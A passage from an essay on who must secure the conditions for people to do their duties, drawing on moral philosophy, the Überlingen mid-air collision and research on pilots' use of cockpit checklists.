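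An airline that accepts the principle can satisfy it in two ways. It can give the pilot enough time for all twelve checks, or it can drop three of them so that she no longer has a duty she can't fulfil. On the second option, the overload paper quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that people who change a moral code to avoid dilemmas always make it less demanding. The three dropped checks would have caught some mistakes, so dropping them puts passengers in more danger, even though it makes the pilot's job easier. Marcus's principle gives no reason to prefer either option.

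### Fairness to the person who takes the blame

The airline's disciplinary rules add a separate reason, because it seems unfair to give someone a task, withhold the means to do it, and then blame her for failing.

1. The airline assigns the twelve checks and blames pilots who do not complete them.
2. It is unfair to blame someone for not doing what she had no reasonable opportunity to do.
3. The airline decides whether the pilots have that opportunity.
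4. Therefore, the airline must give them the opportunity, stop blaming them or withdraw the task.

In *Ethics for the Digital Age*, van den Hoven similarly argues that when we praise an innovation for being responsible, we imply that the people involved "must have been enabled" to find out their options and the consequences of each, and to evaluate both morally. If so, the same surely holds for blame.

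Unlike Marcus's principle, the fairness argument explains why the airline owes something *to the pilots*. But the airline could satisfy that argument merely by no longer disciplining them, and the checks would still go undone. To rule that out, we have to consider the passengers. If they have a claim to an approach that somebody has checked, the airline cannot just drop the checks, and if nobody else can do them, it has to give the pilots more time.

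Consent sometimes answers a complaint of unfairness. A juggler who bets that he can keep twelve balls in the air, for example, cannot complain that the bet was unfair when he drops three. The airline might likewise reply that the pilots knew about the list when they took the job, but a pilot cannot consent on behalf of her passengers, and she may not have many other employers to choose from.

The argument also applies only to people who assign the task or blame others for failing at it. It does not cover an engineer who designs a slow cockpit display that makes each check take ten seconds, because the engineer has done neither.

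### Putting duties where they work

A utilitarian view such as Goodin's can reach that engineer, because it places duties wherever they do most to secure a good outcome.

1. Mistakes on the approach endanger the passengers, so somebody ought to see to it that the crew catches them.
2. That duty should fall on whoever can best secure the outcome.
3. The pilot cannot secure it in 90 seconds, but the airline can, by having the crew change the settings earlier.
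4. Therefore, the airline ought to do so.

This supports a duty to help as well as a duty not to obstruct, and it would apply even if the wind caused the problem. If the engineer could cut each check to seven seconds, so that all twelve took 84 seconds, more easily than the airline could change its procedures, the duty would be the engineer's.

However, on this argument the pilots matter only as a means of catching mistakes. If a computer could do the twelve checks in a second and miss fewer errors, the argument would imply that the airline should take the task away from them. Goodin's analysis of responsibility doesn't specify the means, and enabling a particular person is only one of them. Someone who thinks the airline owes the pilots themselves a job they can do and answer for would find this the wrong kind of reason, even when it leads to the right manual.

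### Duties to build institutions

Political philosophers have faced the same question on a larger scale. Rights to food and shelter obviously take labour and resources to fulfil. Shue (1988), in *Mediating Duties*, points out that rights against interference do too, because communities, usually states, have to protect people from one another. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have rights, and other people have duties to fulfil them.
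2. Fulfilling them takes more than individuals can reasonably do on their own.
3. Institutions can organise the work and share out the burden.
4. Therefore, individuals ought to create such institutions, and to reform existing ones that neglect the work.

Passengers plausibly have a right not to face needless danger, and the airline already exists, so the duty here is to reform it. But such institutions often relieve people of a task instead of equipping them for it. A taxpayer who helps fund a hospital does not have to nurse strangers. Similarly, the airline could give some of the checks to the pilot flying, if he had time for them. That would secure the passengers' right without giving the pilot monitoring any more time.

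Simon Caney, in "Two Kinds of Climate Justice" (2014), distinguishes first-order responsibilities, such as cutting one's own emissions, from second-order responsibilities to ensure that others meet theirs. People can do this by enforcing rules and offering incentives, but also by making it possible for others to comply, so second-order responsibilities include both supervisory and meta-task responsibilities. Caney assigns them to those with the power to carry them out. In the airline case, the meta-task responsibility comes first, because the airline already enforces its rule and punishment can't provide the missing 30 seconds.

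Sometimes nobody has enough power to act alone. Suppose the manufacturer wrote the list, the airline chose the speed, and a public authority decided where the beacon should stand. *Just a Cog in the Machine*, a paper about nanotechnology researchers, applies the philosopher Stephanie Collins's idea of a duty to "collectivize". This duty can arise when something morally pressing needs doing and either no person or group has a duty to do it, or too many of those who have that duty fail to fulfil it. Each party should then take steps towards forming a group that can act. In this case, someone could begin by calling a meeting.

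### Helping, standing aside and withdrawing

It makes a practical difference whether the airline owes the pilots help or only non-interference. Lichtenberg notes in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"* that nobody disputes that we have duties not to harm others, while the existence of duties to give aid is controversial. Varden (2021), in *Duties Positive and Negative*, describes right-wing libertarians who think that refusing to help the sick or the poor may be immoral but is not unjust. She adds that Shue questioned this sharp division in 1980.

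The division between duties to help and duties not to harm matters less when the person who could help also caused the problem. Cruft (2005) explains in *Human Rights and Positive Duties* that the philosopher Thomas Pogge presents policies to relieve world poverty as a response to violations of duties not to harm, which makes them as urgent as a killer's obligation to stop killing. An airline that gives its pilots another 30 seconds is likewise removing an obstacle it created, so even someone who doubts that we owe each other aid should expect the airline to do so.

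| Argument | What it supports | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| "Ought" implies "can" | Releasing the pilot from the full list | Nobody |
| Marcus's principle, for one's own duties | Making the task possible or avoiding it | The pilot |
| Marcus's principle with a ban on preventing others | Not obstructing | Everyone |
| Fairness | Enabling, withdrawing the task or ending the blame | Whoever assigns the task or blames |
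| Goodin's utilitarian ground | Enabling, unless another method works better | Whoever can best secure the outcome |
| Shue's duties to build institutions | Getting the work done, with or without the pilot | Everyone, through institutions |
| Caney's second-order responsibilities | Enabling, as well as incentives and enforcement | Those with the power to do it |

Together, though not individually, these arguments can establish that the airline must enable this pilot to do these checks, provided that the checks are worth doing and she is the right person to do them. The airline should withdraw the checks if they are not worth doing and reassign them if someone else would do them better.

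### Does the duty ever end?

The regress a captain faces in preparing for her own duties also extends to other people. Somebody must make it possible for the airline to revise its manual, somebody must enable that person, and so on.

Duties that concern other duties are ordinary. *Ruth Barcan Marcus and Modality (2)*, a 3:16 AM essay on Marcus's logic of obligation, gives the example of a parent who tells a child always to follow the posted safety rules at the swimming pool. The objection is to an endless series of such duties, because nobody could ever begin if each person had to wait for everyone further back to act.

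But a duty to enable requires action only where someone lacks the ability to do their duty. If the manager responsible for the manual has the text, the authority to change it and a free afternoon, nobody needs to do anything more for him, and the series stops. If he needs the regulator's approval, the series continues to an inspector, and if the inspector has too many manuals to read, to whoever hires inspectors. Each step exists because something specific is missing. The series may also end at a shortage that nobody can fix, in which case the airline should stop demanding all twelve checks.

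### Immoral tasks and high costs

Another objection is that some people should not be able to do their jobs. Nobody owed Eichmann the trains for his transports, for example. Marcus's principle does not imply that anyone did, since it concerns what a person morally ought to do, and running the transports was his task, not a moral duty. For the same reason, Baier's rule does not protect him from obstruction. The utilitarian argument, if anything, supports obstructing him.

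This case is more awkward for the fairness argument. A superior who gave Eichmann the task, withheld the trains and then punished him for failing would, in a narrow sense, have treated him unfairly. But the fairness argument only requires people to supply the means, end the blame or withdraw the task, and here the superior should have withdrawn the task. Most tasks that don't deserve help are much less harmful. If one of the twelve items were a reminder to advertise the airline's credit card, nobody should try to find an extra ten seconds for it.

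Meeting this duty can also be expensive. Lichtenberg describes a common worry that duties to aid, once we admit them, threaten to take over our lives. Suppose the airline makes 200 landings a day at this airport and flies each approach more slowly, adding 30 seconds. That is 100 extra minutes of flying a day, which costs 10,000 dollars at 100 dollars a minute. Whether the airline should pay depends on how often the last three checks catch something serious, and on whether it could get the same result more cheaply. If changing the settings earlier would work as well and require only a new page in the manual, the airline has no excuse for not making that change.

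For easy cases of this kind, *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives* defends the principle that it is wrong to continue a harmful practice when a less harmful alternative does the same job and is affordable and accessible. Surgery without anaesthetic, for example, plausibly became wrong only when ether and chloroform became available around the 1840s. The paper offers this as a sufficient condition for wrongness, so it does not follow that the airline may ignore every expensive remedy. A high price also does not entitle the airline to keep demanding the impossible, because if it cannot afford to let its crews check an approach properly, it can stop flying to that airport.

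### Is the "design turn" new?

Van den Hoven sees this way of thinking as a new phase in ethics. In his introduction to *Designing in Ethics*, he describes how philosophers in the early twentieth century concentrated on moral language and concepts, before an "applied turn" took them into debates about war, abortion and the treatment of animals. He thinks applied ethicists still mostly asked which existing option a person should choose. The "design turn" adds the question of how to create a better option.

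In his example, many people each dump a little waste into a river. No single person does any harm, but together they pollute the drinking water. A community can outlaw dumping and develop affordable waste-water treatment instead of puzzling over how much to blame each person. In the airline case, the design question is why the pilot has only 90 seconds, whereas the older question would be which three checks she should skip.

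The philosopher Norbert Paulo, who reviewed the book, doubts that any of this is new. He calls its picture of applied ethics a caricature and points out that Aristotle had already discussed how well different constitutions serve the purpose of the state. Van de Poel proposes in the book a design method of setting goals, comparing alternatives and learning from experience, which reminds Paulo of John Dewey. Paulo also wonders which earlier ethicist would have rejected Marcus's principle.

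Paulo seems to be right that the idea is old, but it can still be a good one. His question about Marcus's principle is also less damaging than it looks. Hardly anyone would object to avoiding dilemmas of one's own, but the principle becomes controversial when it also requires us to keep it possible for other people to do their duties. The libertarians Varden describes would not let anyone enforce a general duty of that kind.

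*Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, a paper about the Dutch contact-tracing app Coronamelder, makes a more practical criticism. A panel of experts drew up a list of values for the app. The result met a list of ethical standards, and many people praised it as an ethical success. But the panel had asked when such an app would be effective, not whether an app was the right solution. The same could happen in the cockpit. A designer might build a display that fits all twelve checks into 90 seconds, so that every pilot could finally do what the manual requires, without anyone having asked whether the pilot monitoring should spend that part of the approach reading a list.

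## Who must secure the conditions: the operator, the designer or the organisation?

In the case of the twelve checks, the airline wrote the list, set the speed and disciplined the pilots, so it was fairly clear who had to act. Usually different people control these things. The simplest rule for assigning the duty is van den Hoven's original one: anyone who takes on a task must also secure the conditions for it. Under this rule somebody is always responsible, and that person is often the first to notice when something is missing. For example, a pilot who cannot read a display at night will know before the designer does.

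Rooksby accepts the rule, with reservations, for people who work alone, but rejects it for people who work in groups, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

### The lone dog-feeder

Rooksby imagines a man who has to feed his dog and takes the bus to the butcher's every Saturday to buy meat. He must keep his Saturdays free and know which bus to catch. These conditions concern his own capacities and plans, so she calls the duty to secure them an *internal* meta-task responsibility. He also depends on circumstances and other people, since the bus has to run and the shop has to have meat. The duty to secure those conditions is an *external* one.

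Both duties involve ascertaining and ensuring. The man can ascertain that the shop has meat by telephoning the butcher, and ensure it by placing an order. How much he has to ensure depends on the plan he chooses. If he needs chopped chicken livers, he must ensure that the shop will have them, but he could avoid this by buying tinned dog food instead. Rooksby finds external duties rather far-fetched even for someone who works alone, and she would require him at most to take reasonable steps, which would not include keeping the bus company in business.

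An operator has fewer alternative plans than the dog-feeder. If the usual control centre is short of staff, a captain cannot choose a different one. But she can often find out whether a condition is met, even when she cannot ensure that it is. She may be unable to repair a broken de-icing truck, for example, but she can find out that it is broken and refuse to take off with ice on the wings.

### Duties that belong to the group

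Rooksby's argument about groups goes roughly as follows:

1. The members of a group divide a large task into parts. Each does her own part and intends that together they will complete the whole.
2. If one member cannot do her part, the others must see to it that somebody does, because they are all committed to the whole task.
3. This duty falls on the rest of the group together. It does not fall on any particular member until the group decides who should take it on.
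4. The same is true of the duty to make each part possible.
5. Therefore, the conditions that are external for one member are internal for the group, and the group must secure them.

Whether the mechanics have the right spare parts is an external matter for a pilot but an internal one for the airline, which employs both. The airline can meet the duty by appointing managers or monitors, or by paying an independent body to assess how it works. Once it has done so, Rooksby sees no need for individual members to see to the matter separately.

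Aviation gives some reason to doubt that last step, because a second check often catches what the first missed. A captain looks at the fuel gauges even though the refueller has already measured the fuel. But the airline decides who repeats which checks, so this is a point about how a group should share out its duties, and Rooksby can accept it.

Her argument has a more serious limitation, which she notes in a footnote. It is most plausible for equals who decide together how to organise their work, and less plausible when only some members make the decisions or when an organisation assigns tasks to posts that anyone might fill. Both are true of an airline, where a newly hired co-pilot has never agreed with her colleagues on how to run the maintenance department. But it would be strange to conclude from this that the co-pilot must secure the conditions herself. If only a few people decide how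 the group works, it seems fairer for them to bear most of the duty.

### What a junior employee cannot find out

Managers could still give every employee external duties. Rooksby advises against this for two reasons, which she calls the Demandingness Problem and the Source of the Error Problem.

The Demandingness Problem is that most employees cannot find the errors in the systems they use. A pilot might notice that her map lacks a runway she can see from the window, but she will not find a mistake in the program that draws the map. She could ask an expert, but she could assess the expert's opinion no better than she could assess the program. It is also unclear what anyone would gain if a hundred pilots each commissioned an inspection when the airline could commission regular inspections for all of them.

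The Source of the Error Problem arises because information systems pass on what people type in as well as what computers work out, and the user often cannot tell which is which. Suppose a co-pilot reads on her screen that the mechanics have repaired a fault. If this is false, the cause may be a software error, a slip by a mechanic, or a lie by a manager who wanted the aircraft to leave on time. A co-pilot with a full external duty would have to find out whether her superiors were deceiving her. This would be difficult, and she could lose her job over it.

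Rooksby concludes that we cannot automatically hold people accountable for failing in their external duties, since that would sometimes require them to do the impossible. She allows that giving everyone such duties may be best in a particular workplace. Organisations should decide by asking what produces good outcomes and what is fair. Her two problems are strong objections to making junior staff *ensure* that the system works, or even search it for errors. They are much weaker objections to a duty to report faults that staff happen to notice, which requires no special expertise.

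### Naming someone

Rooksby concedes that her account may leave "no obvious candidate to hold answerable for a disaster", but she calls that a different sort of problem. She is right that the co-pilot is not responsible just because there is no other candidate. But van den Hoven introduced meta-task responsibilities largely to prevent such gaps, so it matters whether her version leaves one. Braham and van Hees call a situation a "responsibility void" when several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible.

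In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) discusses the problem of many hands, which is that so many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the results. He thinks we often give up too early on holding individuals responsible. The common excuse that someone else would have done the same thing fails, because if it worked for one official it would work for all of them, and nobody would be responsible. An executive also can't plead ignorance merely because he did not foresee a specific mistake, if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

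Even so, Thompson accepts that the faults we can find in individuals often look small beside the harm the organisation did. He therefore turns from responsibility for the outcome to responsibility for the structure that produced it. Officials are responsible if they knew about a flaw in the structure, had the authority to correct it and left it alone. But many people also shape an organisation's structure, and some of them left long ago, so looking for past designers can raise the same problem.

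Thompson's solution to the problem of many hands is to appoint particular people as overseers, who monitor the organisation's structure and either change it when necessary or recommend changes. If they neglect this and a disaster follows, we know whom to blame, however many others contributed to it. Thompson thinks this requires new offices, because adding the duty to existing staff's job descriptions would not be enough. He admits that it is ironic to solve the problem by adding more people.

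The overseers have to be independent, so that nobody can put undue pressure on them, and they have to know the organisation well. These requirements can conflict, because much of the best information comes from friends inside the organisation, whom an overseer may be reluctant to criticise.

Rooksby says that the group must decide who will secure the conditions, and Thompson adds that the decision should name the people responsible. If the group never names anyone, the most reasonable view is that the duty stays with whoever had the authority to appoint someone.

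### What the designer must hand over

The designer of a system often works for a different company from the people who use it, so they don't belong to the same group. Auke Pols explains how responsibility can pass between them in a chapter of van de Poel and Goldberg's *Philosophy and Engineering* (2010). He draws on the idea of a use plan, a series of considered actions that involve handling an object. *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans* gives the example of the steps from opening a car door to releasing the hand brake.

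According to Pols, an engineer transfers responsibility for an object to a user if five conditions hold:

1. The engineer is morally responsible for the object to begin with.
2. The engineer successfully communicates at least one rational use plan for it.
3. It is physically possible, under normal conditions, to carry out the plan with the object.
4. The user is able to carry out the plan.
5. The user has access to the object.

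A user's plan is rational only if she believes that the object works, that the circumstances are suitable, and that she has the necessary skill and any other items she needs. The engineer should alert her to any of these conditions that she might not take for granted. In a country where most cars have automatic gearboxes, for example, the instructions for a manual car should mention that changing gear takes practice. No sharp line separates what the engineer must mention from what he can leave to common knowledge, and instructions full of warnings may put people off reading them. Pols suggests that what the engineer must mention depends partly on how dangerous a mistake would be.

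Some responsibilities never pass to the user. An engineer who supplies a torture device with excellent instructions still violates his duty to the public. An engineer may also have to recall a product if later tests reveal a defect.

Pols also discusses a case in which one person's responsibility does not shrink as another's grows, although the word "transfer" can suggest that it must. A learner drives a car with two sets of controls, and the instructor could take over at any moment. When she turns right and he lets her, both are fully responsible for what follows. Pols also mentions a Swedish policy that makes the designers of road systems "ultimately responsible" for traffic safety without relieving drivers of their own responsibility.

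Pols deliberately uses a simple model with one engineer and one user. Mark Coeckelbergh's chapter in the same book describes a case involving many more people, a gas leak at the Norwegian offshore platform Snorre A. The platform had changed hands several times, and some of the contracts put safety at risk. Coeckelbergh thinks that people who work in business often cannot imagine what their decisions will do on a platform. The official investigations examined only the unit that operated the platform.

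The philosopher Maarten Franssen points out that operators are components of a system as well as persons with duties. A designer who treats a pilot as a component relies on her to respond to a signal in a certain way, but as a person the pilot also has to consider whether she ought to respond that way. A use plan therefore has to make clear when the system needs an immediate response and when the pilot can use her own judgement.

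### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. One was a Russian Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. The other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. All 71 people died. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that part of German airspace. They worked for Skyguide, a Swiss company that had succeeded the state's air traffic service the year before. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

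Zurich normally had two controllers and two assistants on the night shift. Once traffic grew quiet, one controller would rest in a lounge out of calling distance, usually until morning. The controllers had arranged this among themselves, and the managers had tolerated it for years. That night, the second controller left about twenty minutes before the collision. Neither man knew yet that a delayed Airbus would need guidance into the nearby airport of Friedrichshafen. The controller who stayed had to plan the traffic, direct it by radar, handle the Airbus and take over some of the supervisor's work. He used two screens and two radio frequencies, rolling his chair between them.

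Meanwhile, technicians were changing the way the computers divided up the upper airspace. To do this, they put the radar into a back-up mode, which lacked the visual warning that normally appears about two minutes before two aircraft would come too close. They also switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. The back-up telephone had a fault, and the controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on it.

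Skyguide's written notices did not explain that the visual warning would disappear, and they did not mention the telephones. Both controllers said afterwards that they had not known of the notices. The roster gave them ten minutes a day to read notices, and nobody recorded whether they had. The system manager briefed them orally but left out the details about the radar. He remained on duty, and a member of the management was there to coordinate the work, but nobody had told the controller what their roles were.

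Both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which works independently of ground equipment. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft, predicts their paths and warns the pilots if another aircraft may come too close. If the danger continues, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller could not see these commands.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
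| 128 | An alarm in the control centre at Karlsruhe detects the conflict. Controllers there soon start ringing Zurich and try eleven times without success |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | The Zurich computer issues an audible alarm, which nobody in the room hears |
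| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller is now busy with the Airbus and does not hear |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, both descending |

In the Tupolev, a co-pilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller "is guiding us down". Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed the first TCAS commands accurately.

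The rules did not make it clear that pilots should follow a TCAS command over a controller's instruction. The Tupolev's operations manual ranked the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide required pilots to follow a TCAS command, but it also called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, left the choice to the pilots' best judgement. It had published a clear warning against manoeuvring opposite to a command, but in an annex that consists mainly of technical specifications.

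In Pols's terms, nobody had successfully communicated a rational use plan, because the instructions conflicted on what to do in the crew's situation. A better manual for one airline would have fixed only part of the problem. TCAS coordinates its commands between two aircraft, so each crew's safety depends on a crew that may have trained in another country from different documents. The BFU therefore held that the system makes sense only if crews everywhere follow its commands. Franssen's distinction also applies, because TCAS depended on pilots starting the manoeuvre within five seconds, while under the ICAO rules the same pilots had to weigh up what to do.

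The table lists the main conditions that were missing and the people who could have supplied them.

| What was missing | Who could have supplied it |
|---|---|
| A second controller at the desk | The colleague, by staying, and the managers, by ending the practice |
| Knowledge of what the technicians had switched off | The authors of the notices, the system manager and the coordinator |
| A working telephone line | The planners of the maintenance, by testing the back-up first |
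| A clear rule for conflicting commands | ICAO above all, then national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines |
| A way for the controller to see the TCAS commands | The organisations that could have introduced an automatic link to the ground |

The controller could have supplied very little of this himself. He might have asked his colleague to stay, or the remaining assistant to make the telephone calls. The BFU thought he misjudged his priorities, but also that he was in no position to do all his tasks safely. Rooksby's Demandingness Problem fits his situation well, because he could hardly have tested the telephones or rewritten the notices during his shift.

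The arrangement for resting at night is more awkward for her argument, which best suits groups of equals who decide together how to share their work. The controllers were something like such a group. Their decision gave everyone who took part a night's rest, but it was dangerous. So a group can settle who does what and may still need somebody independent to examine the result, as Thompson proposes.

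German law gives the BFU the sole aim of preventing further accidents, so its report does not assign blame. Thompson thinks investigators lose something by leaving individuals out, and he criticises the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for doing so. In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision. Three managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth employee a fine. The court acquitted four others. The controller never stood trial, because a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed him in 2004.

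The convictions support Thompson's claim that we can identify the individuals responsible for a failure more easily if we describe it precisely. It is hard to say who caused the collision, but much easier to say who allowed one controller to work alone at night. The managers could not plead ignorance of that practice, since they had tolerated it for years. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly. But the trial concerned only Skyguide's staff, not the organisations that had written the contradictory rules about TCAS.

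### Time, training and somewhere to report

For workplaces like the one in Zurich, Rooksby suggests that employers should allow extra time for any supervisory or meta-task duties they assign and train staff more thoroughly in the systems they use. Employees, she suggests, can use their quieter hours to think about unnecessary time pressure and odd computer behaviour, and report both. Where the organisation has neglected its duty, she recommends exploring internal ombudsmen, open-door policies and anonymous complaints centres, which she takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. She also mentions a proposal by Bovens and Stavros Zouridis to review the effects on information systems whenever public bodies introduce new rules. A similar review before the maintenance in Zurich could have listed what each workstation would lose.

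People are less likely to report mistakes if they expect to suffer for it, and aviation has tried to remove that fear. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that pilots and controllers could report their own mistakes in confidence and, in most cases, without punishment. Danish controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system and more than 900 in its first year. The increase was so large that most incidents must previously have gone unreported. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports since 1976 and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

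This is good evidence that protection makes people report. It is harder to tell how many accidents the reports prevent. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but airlines also introduced better engines, better training and TCAS itself over the same period.

Skyguide's history is a reason for caution. Its safety policy of October 2001 mentioned a confidential, non-punitive reporting scheme as a possibility. Five months earlier, the controller who would later be on duty during the Überlingen collision had let two aircraft come too close while working alone. Swiss investigators attributed this partly to his misjudgement, but the BFU notes that the lack of a second controller made the situation worse. The company talked to him for thirty minutes, kept no record of the conversation, and added a scale to the radar screens to help controllers judge distances. It did not stop controllers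 from working alone at night, and on the night of the collision the scale was unavailable because of maintenance work.

Skyguide's managers already knew what a confidential report about the night shift would have contained. The report could have helped only if it had reached someone who had the authority to keep a second controller at the desk and would have been held accountable for leaving the roster unchanged.

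## How do checklists help pilots do what they ought to do, and when do they fail?

A checklist is among the cheapest things an airline can provide to help pilots do what they ought to do. It costs a few sheets of card, whereas a second controller on the night shift costs a salary. Researchers have spent decades observing how pilots use checklists.

Pilots usually trace the checklist to 30 October 1935, when the Model 299, Boeing's prototype of the B-17 bomber, crashed just after take-off from Wright Field in Ohio. The crew had forgotten to release a lock that holds the tail's control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. The aircraft climbed too steeply and stalled, and two of the five men on board died. A literature review, *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, begins its history of forgotten steps with this crash. The crew were experienced and knew about the lock, so more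 instruction would probably have helped little. The army's pilots responded by writing short lists of what to do at each stage of a flight. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA, found that a list from 1943 closely resembled modern ones.

US law now requires airlines to give their crews checklists designed so that nobody has to rely on memory to know what to check. Crews must follow these checklists. The law therefore gives the airline a meta-task responsibility and the pilots a task responsibility.

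### How a checklist works

Crews use checklists in two ways. With "read-and-do", a pilot reads an item, carries it out and moves on to the next. With "do-and-verify", a pilot first sets all the switches from memory, in a fixed sweep across the panels called a flow. The crew then goes through the list to confirm that everything is set correctly. The Flight Safety Foundation calls the first a "do list" and the second a "verification list".

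Airlines mostly use do-and-verify for normal flying because it gives the crew two chances to get each item right. Suppose a pilot forgets a certain item on one flight in 1,000, and the check misses one such omission in ten. The aircraft takes off with the item undone only once in 10,000 flights. But if the pilot answers from habit without looking, the rate goes back to one in 1,000.

Many checklists use challenge and response to make pilots more likely to actually look at what they are checking. One pilot reads out "flaps", and the other looks at the flap indicator and answers with the setting it shows. (Flaps are wing panels that pilots extend so that the aircraft can fly slowly enough to take off and land.) "Flaps fifteen" is a better answer than "set", because a pilot can say "set" without reading the indicator.

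A crew also needs a reminder to start a checklist. AeroSafety World (2008) describes three kinds: a spoken command, a condition such as an engine fire, and a place, such as the approach to the runway. After that, finishing each item reminds the pilots of the next. An interruption can disrupt this sequence, keep the crew from noticing the first reminder, or leave a pilot falsely remembering that she did something she only meant to do.

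The table shows which enabling condition each feature serves.

| Feature | How it helps | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Written items in a fixed order | The crew need not recall what to check | Knowledge |
| Challenge and response | A second person looks, and a junior pilot has a routine reason to question a captain | Knowledge and authority |
| A trigger | The crew starts while there is still time to correct a mistake | Time |
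| A call of "checklist complete" | Both pilots know that they have finished | Knowledge |
| Short items in plain words | A tired or frightened crew can still follow them | Ability |
| A few emergency steps learned by heart | Nobody has to find the right page first | Time |

Control is missing from the table, because a checklist can reveal that the flap lever no longer works but can't repair it.

Emergency checklists have to work under worse conditions, when crews may be tired, overloaded and anxious, and are doing things they have otherwise done only in a simulator. Most emergency checklists are therefore read-and-do. *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a briefing by the consultancy PRISM, reports that airlines have been reducing the number of steps crews must memorize, usually to between one and three per emergency.

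The crew also has to choose the right list. Burian, a NASA researcher, points out that when an engine stops and its oil pressure drops, the low-oil-pressure message can lead pilots to the checklist for that problem instead of the one for a lost engine. Instructors have often seen crews make this mistake in simulators. The two situations look alike on the display, and checklists rarely include the extra information that would help a crew tell such cases apart.

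Even the right checklist can take too long to complete. In September 1998, fire broke out on Swissair Flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people aboard. AeroSafety World's *Checking the Checklists* (2016) credits that accident, more than almost any other, with making the industry reconsider what crews should do about smoke from an unknown source. Older checklists concentrated on finding the source, but newer ones include an early reminder that the crew may have to land at once.

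### A checklist nobody ran

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255, an MD-82, took off from Detroit with its flaps retracted. It barely left the ground, hit a lamp post and crashed onto a road. The accident killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two people on the ground.

The flaps were on the taxi checklist, but the pilots never ran it. As they began to taxi, the controller gave them a different runway than they had expected. The first officer had to collect new information about it, and the captain missed a turn. The MD-82 also had an alarm that should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles with the flaps in the wrong position. It was silent because it had no electrical power, and the investigators never established why.

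The pilots had a suitable list, several minutes to use it, and the authority to stop the aircraft until they had finished. They breached their task responsibility, particularly the duty to check that the process they relied on was still working. The interruptions explain the mistake and perhaps reduce the blame, but runway changes are an ordinary part of the job.

The alarm's silence was a separate failure and doesn't excuse the pilots, since the alarm was there to catch omissions like theirs. But whoever was responsible for the alarm had a duty to the crew and the passengers. If a mechanic or an earlier crew had cut the power and told nobody, that person breached a meta-task responsibility. If a component failed, perhaps nobody did. The manufacturer's responsibility is clearer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended a modification so that an existing warning light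 would come on whenever the alarm lost power. A crew that knows its alarm isn't working can take extra care with the flaps.

Other crews have made the same mistake as the Detroit crew, which suggests that the Detroit crew was not unusually careless. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist. In August 2008 another MD-82 crashed in Madrid, again with its flaps in the wrong position and a silent alarm. After the first few such accidents, people who write checklists or design alarms can't claim that this sort of mistake was hard to foresee.

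### What researchers saw in the cockpit

According to the aviation news service AIN (2023), after the Detroit crash and another accident, the NTSB asked the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for research into how best to present a checklist. In the NASA studies that followed, Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener observed 42 crews on 72 flights, for about 140 hours in all, and they published the fieldwork in full in *Cockpit Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1993). They saw pilots read several items in one breath, answer that an item was correct when it was not, and abandon checklists after an interruption.

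Some of the causes lay outside the cockpit. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991), in its account of the NASA work, mentions a DC-9 checklist with 81 items. Long checklists and tight schedules tempt crews to take shortcuts, and the airline is responsible for both the checklists and the schedules. The airline can also make checklists more resistant to interruptions. Degani and Wiener advised putting the most critical items near the beginning and repeating on a later list any items the crew might have to change, such as the flaps.

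Many airlines revised their checklists in response. Two decades later, Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, looked at how well crews were doing. Berman, himself an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. He noted every departure from the airline's written procedures, however small, and recorded 899 of them, about 15 per flight:

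- 194 in the use of checklists
- 391 in monitoring, such as a call that came late or never
- 314 in flying the aircraft and operating its systems

Berman saw no more than two checklist deviations on about half of the flights, and between three and 13 on the other half. The most common kind was skipping the flow and using a do-and-verify list as a read-and-do list, which removes one of the crew's two chances to get each item right. The second most common was answering without looking. Together, these two kinds made up nearly half of all the checklist deviations.

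These figures make the deviations sound more common and more serious than they were. One of the airlines had 197 items on its ten normal checklists, and a pilot can get each item wrong in several ways, so crews probably erred in well under one per cent of the cases where they could have. Dismukes and Berman also examined the consequences of the deviations on about half of the flights. They found none in 89 per cent of cases. Another nine per cent left the aircraft in a state it should not have been in, such as flying at the wrong speed or approaching the runway too fast.

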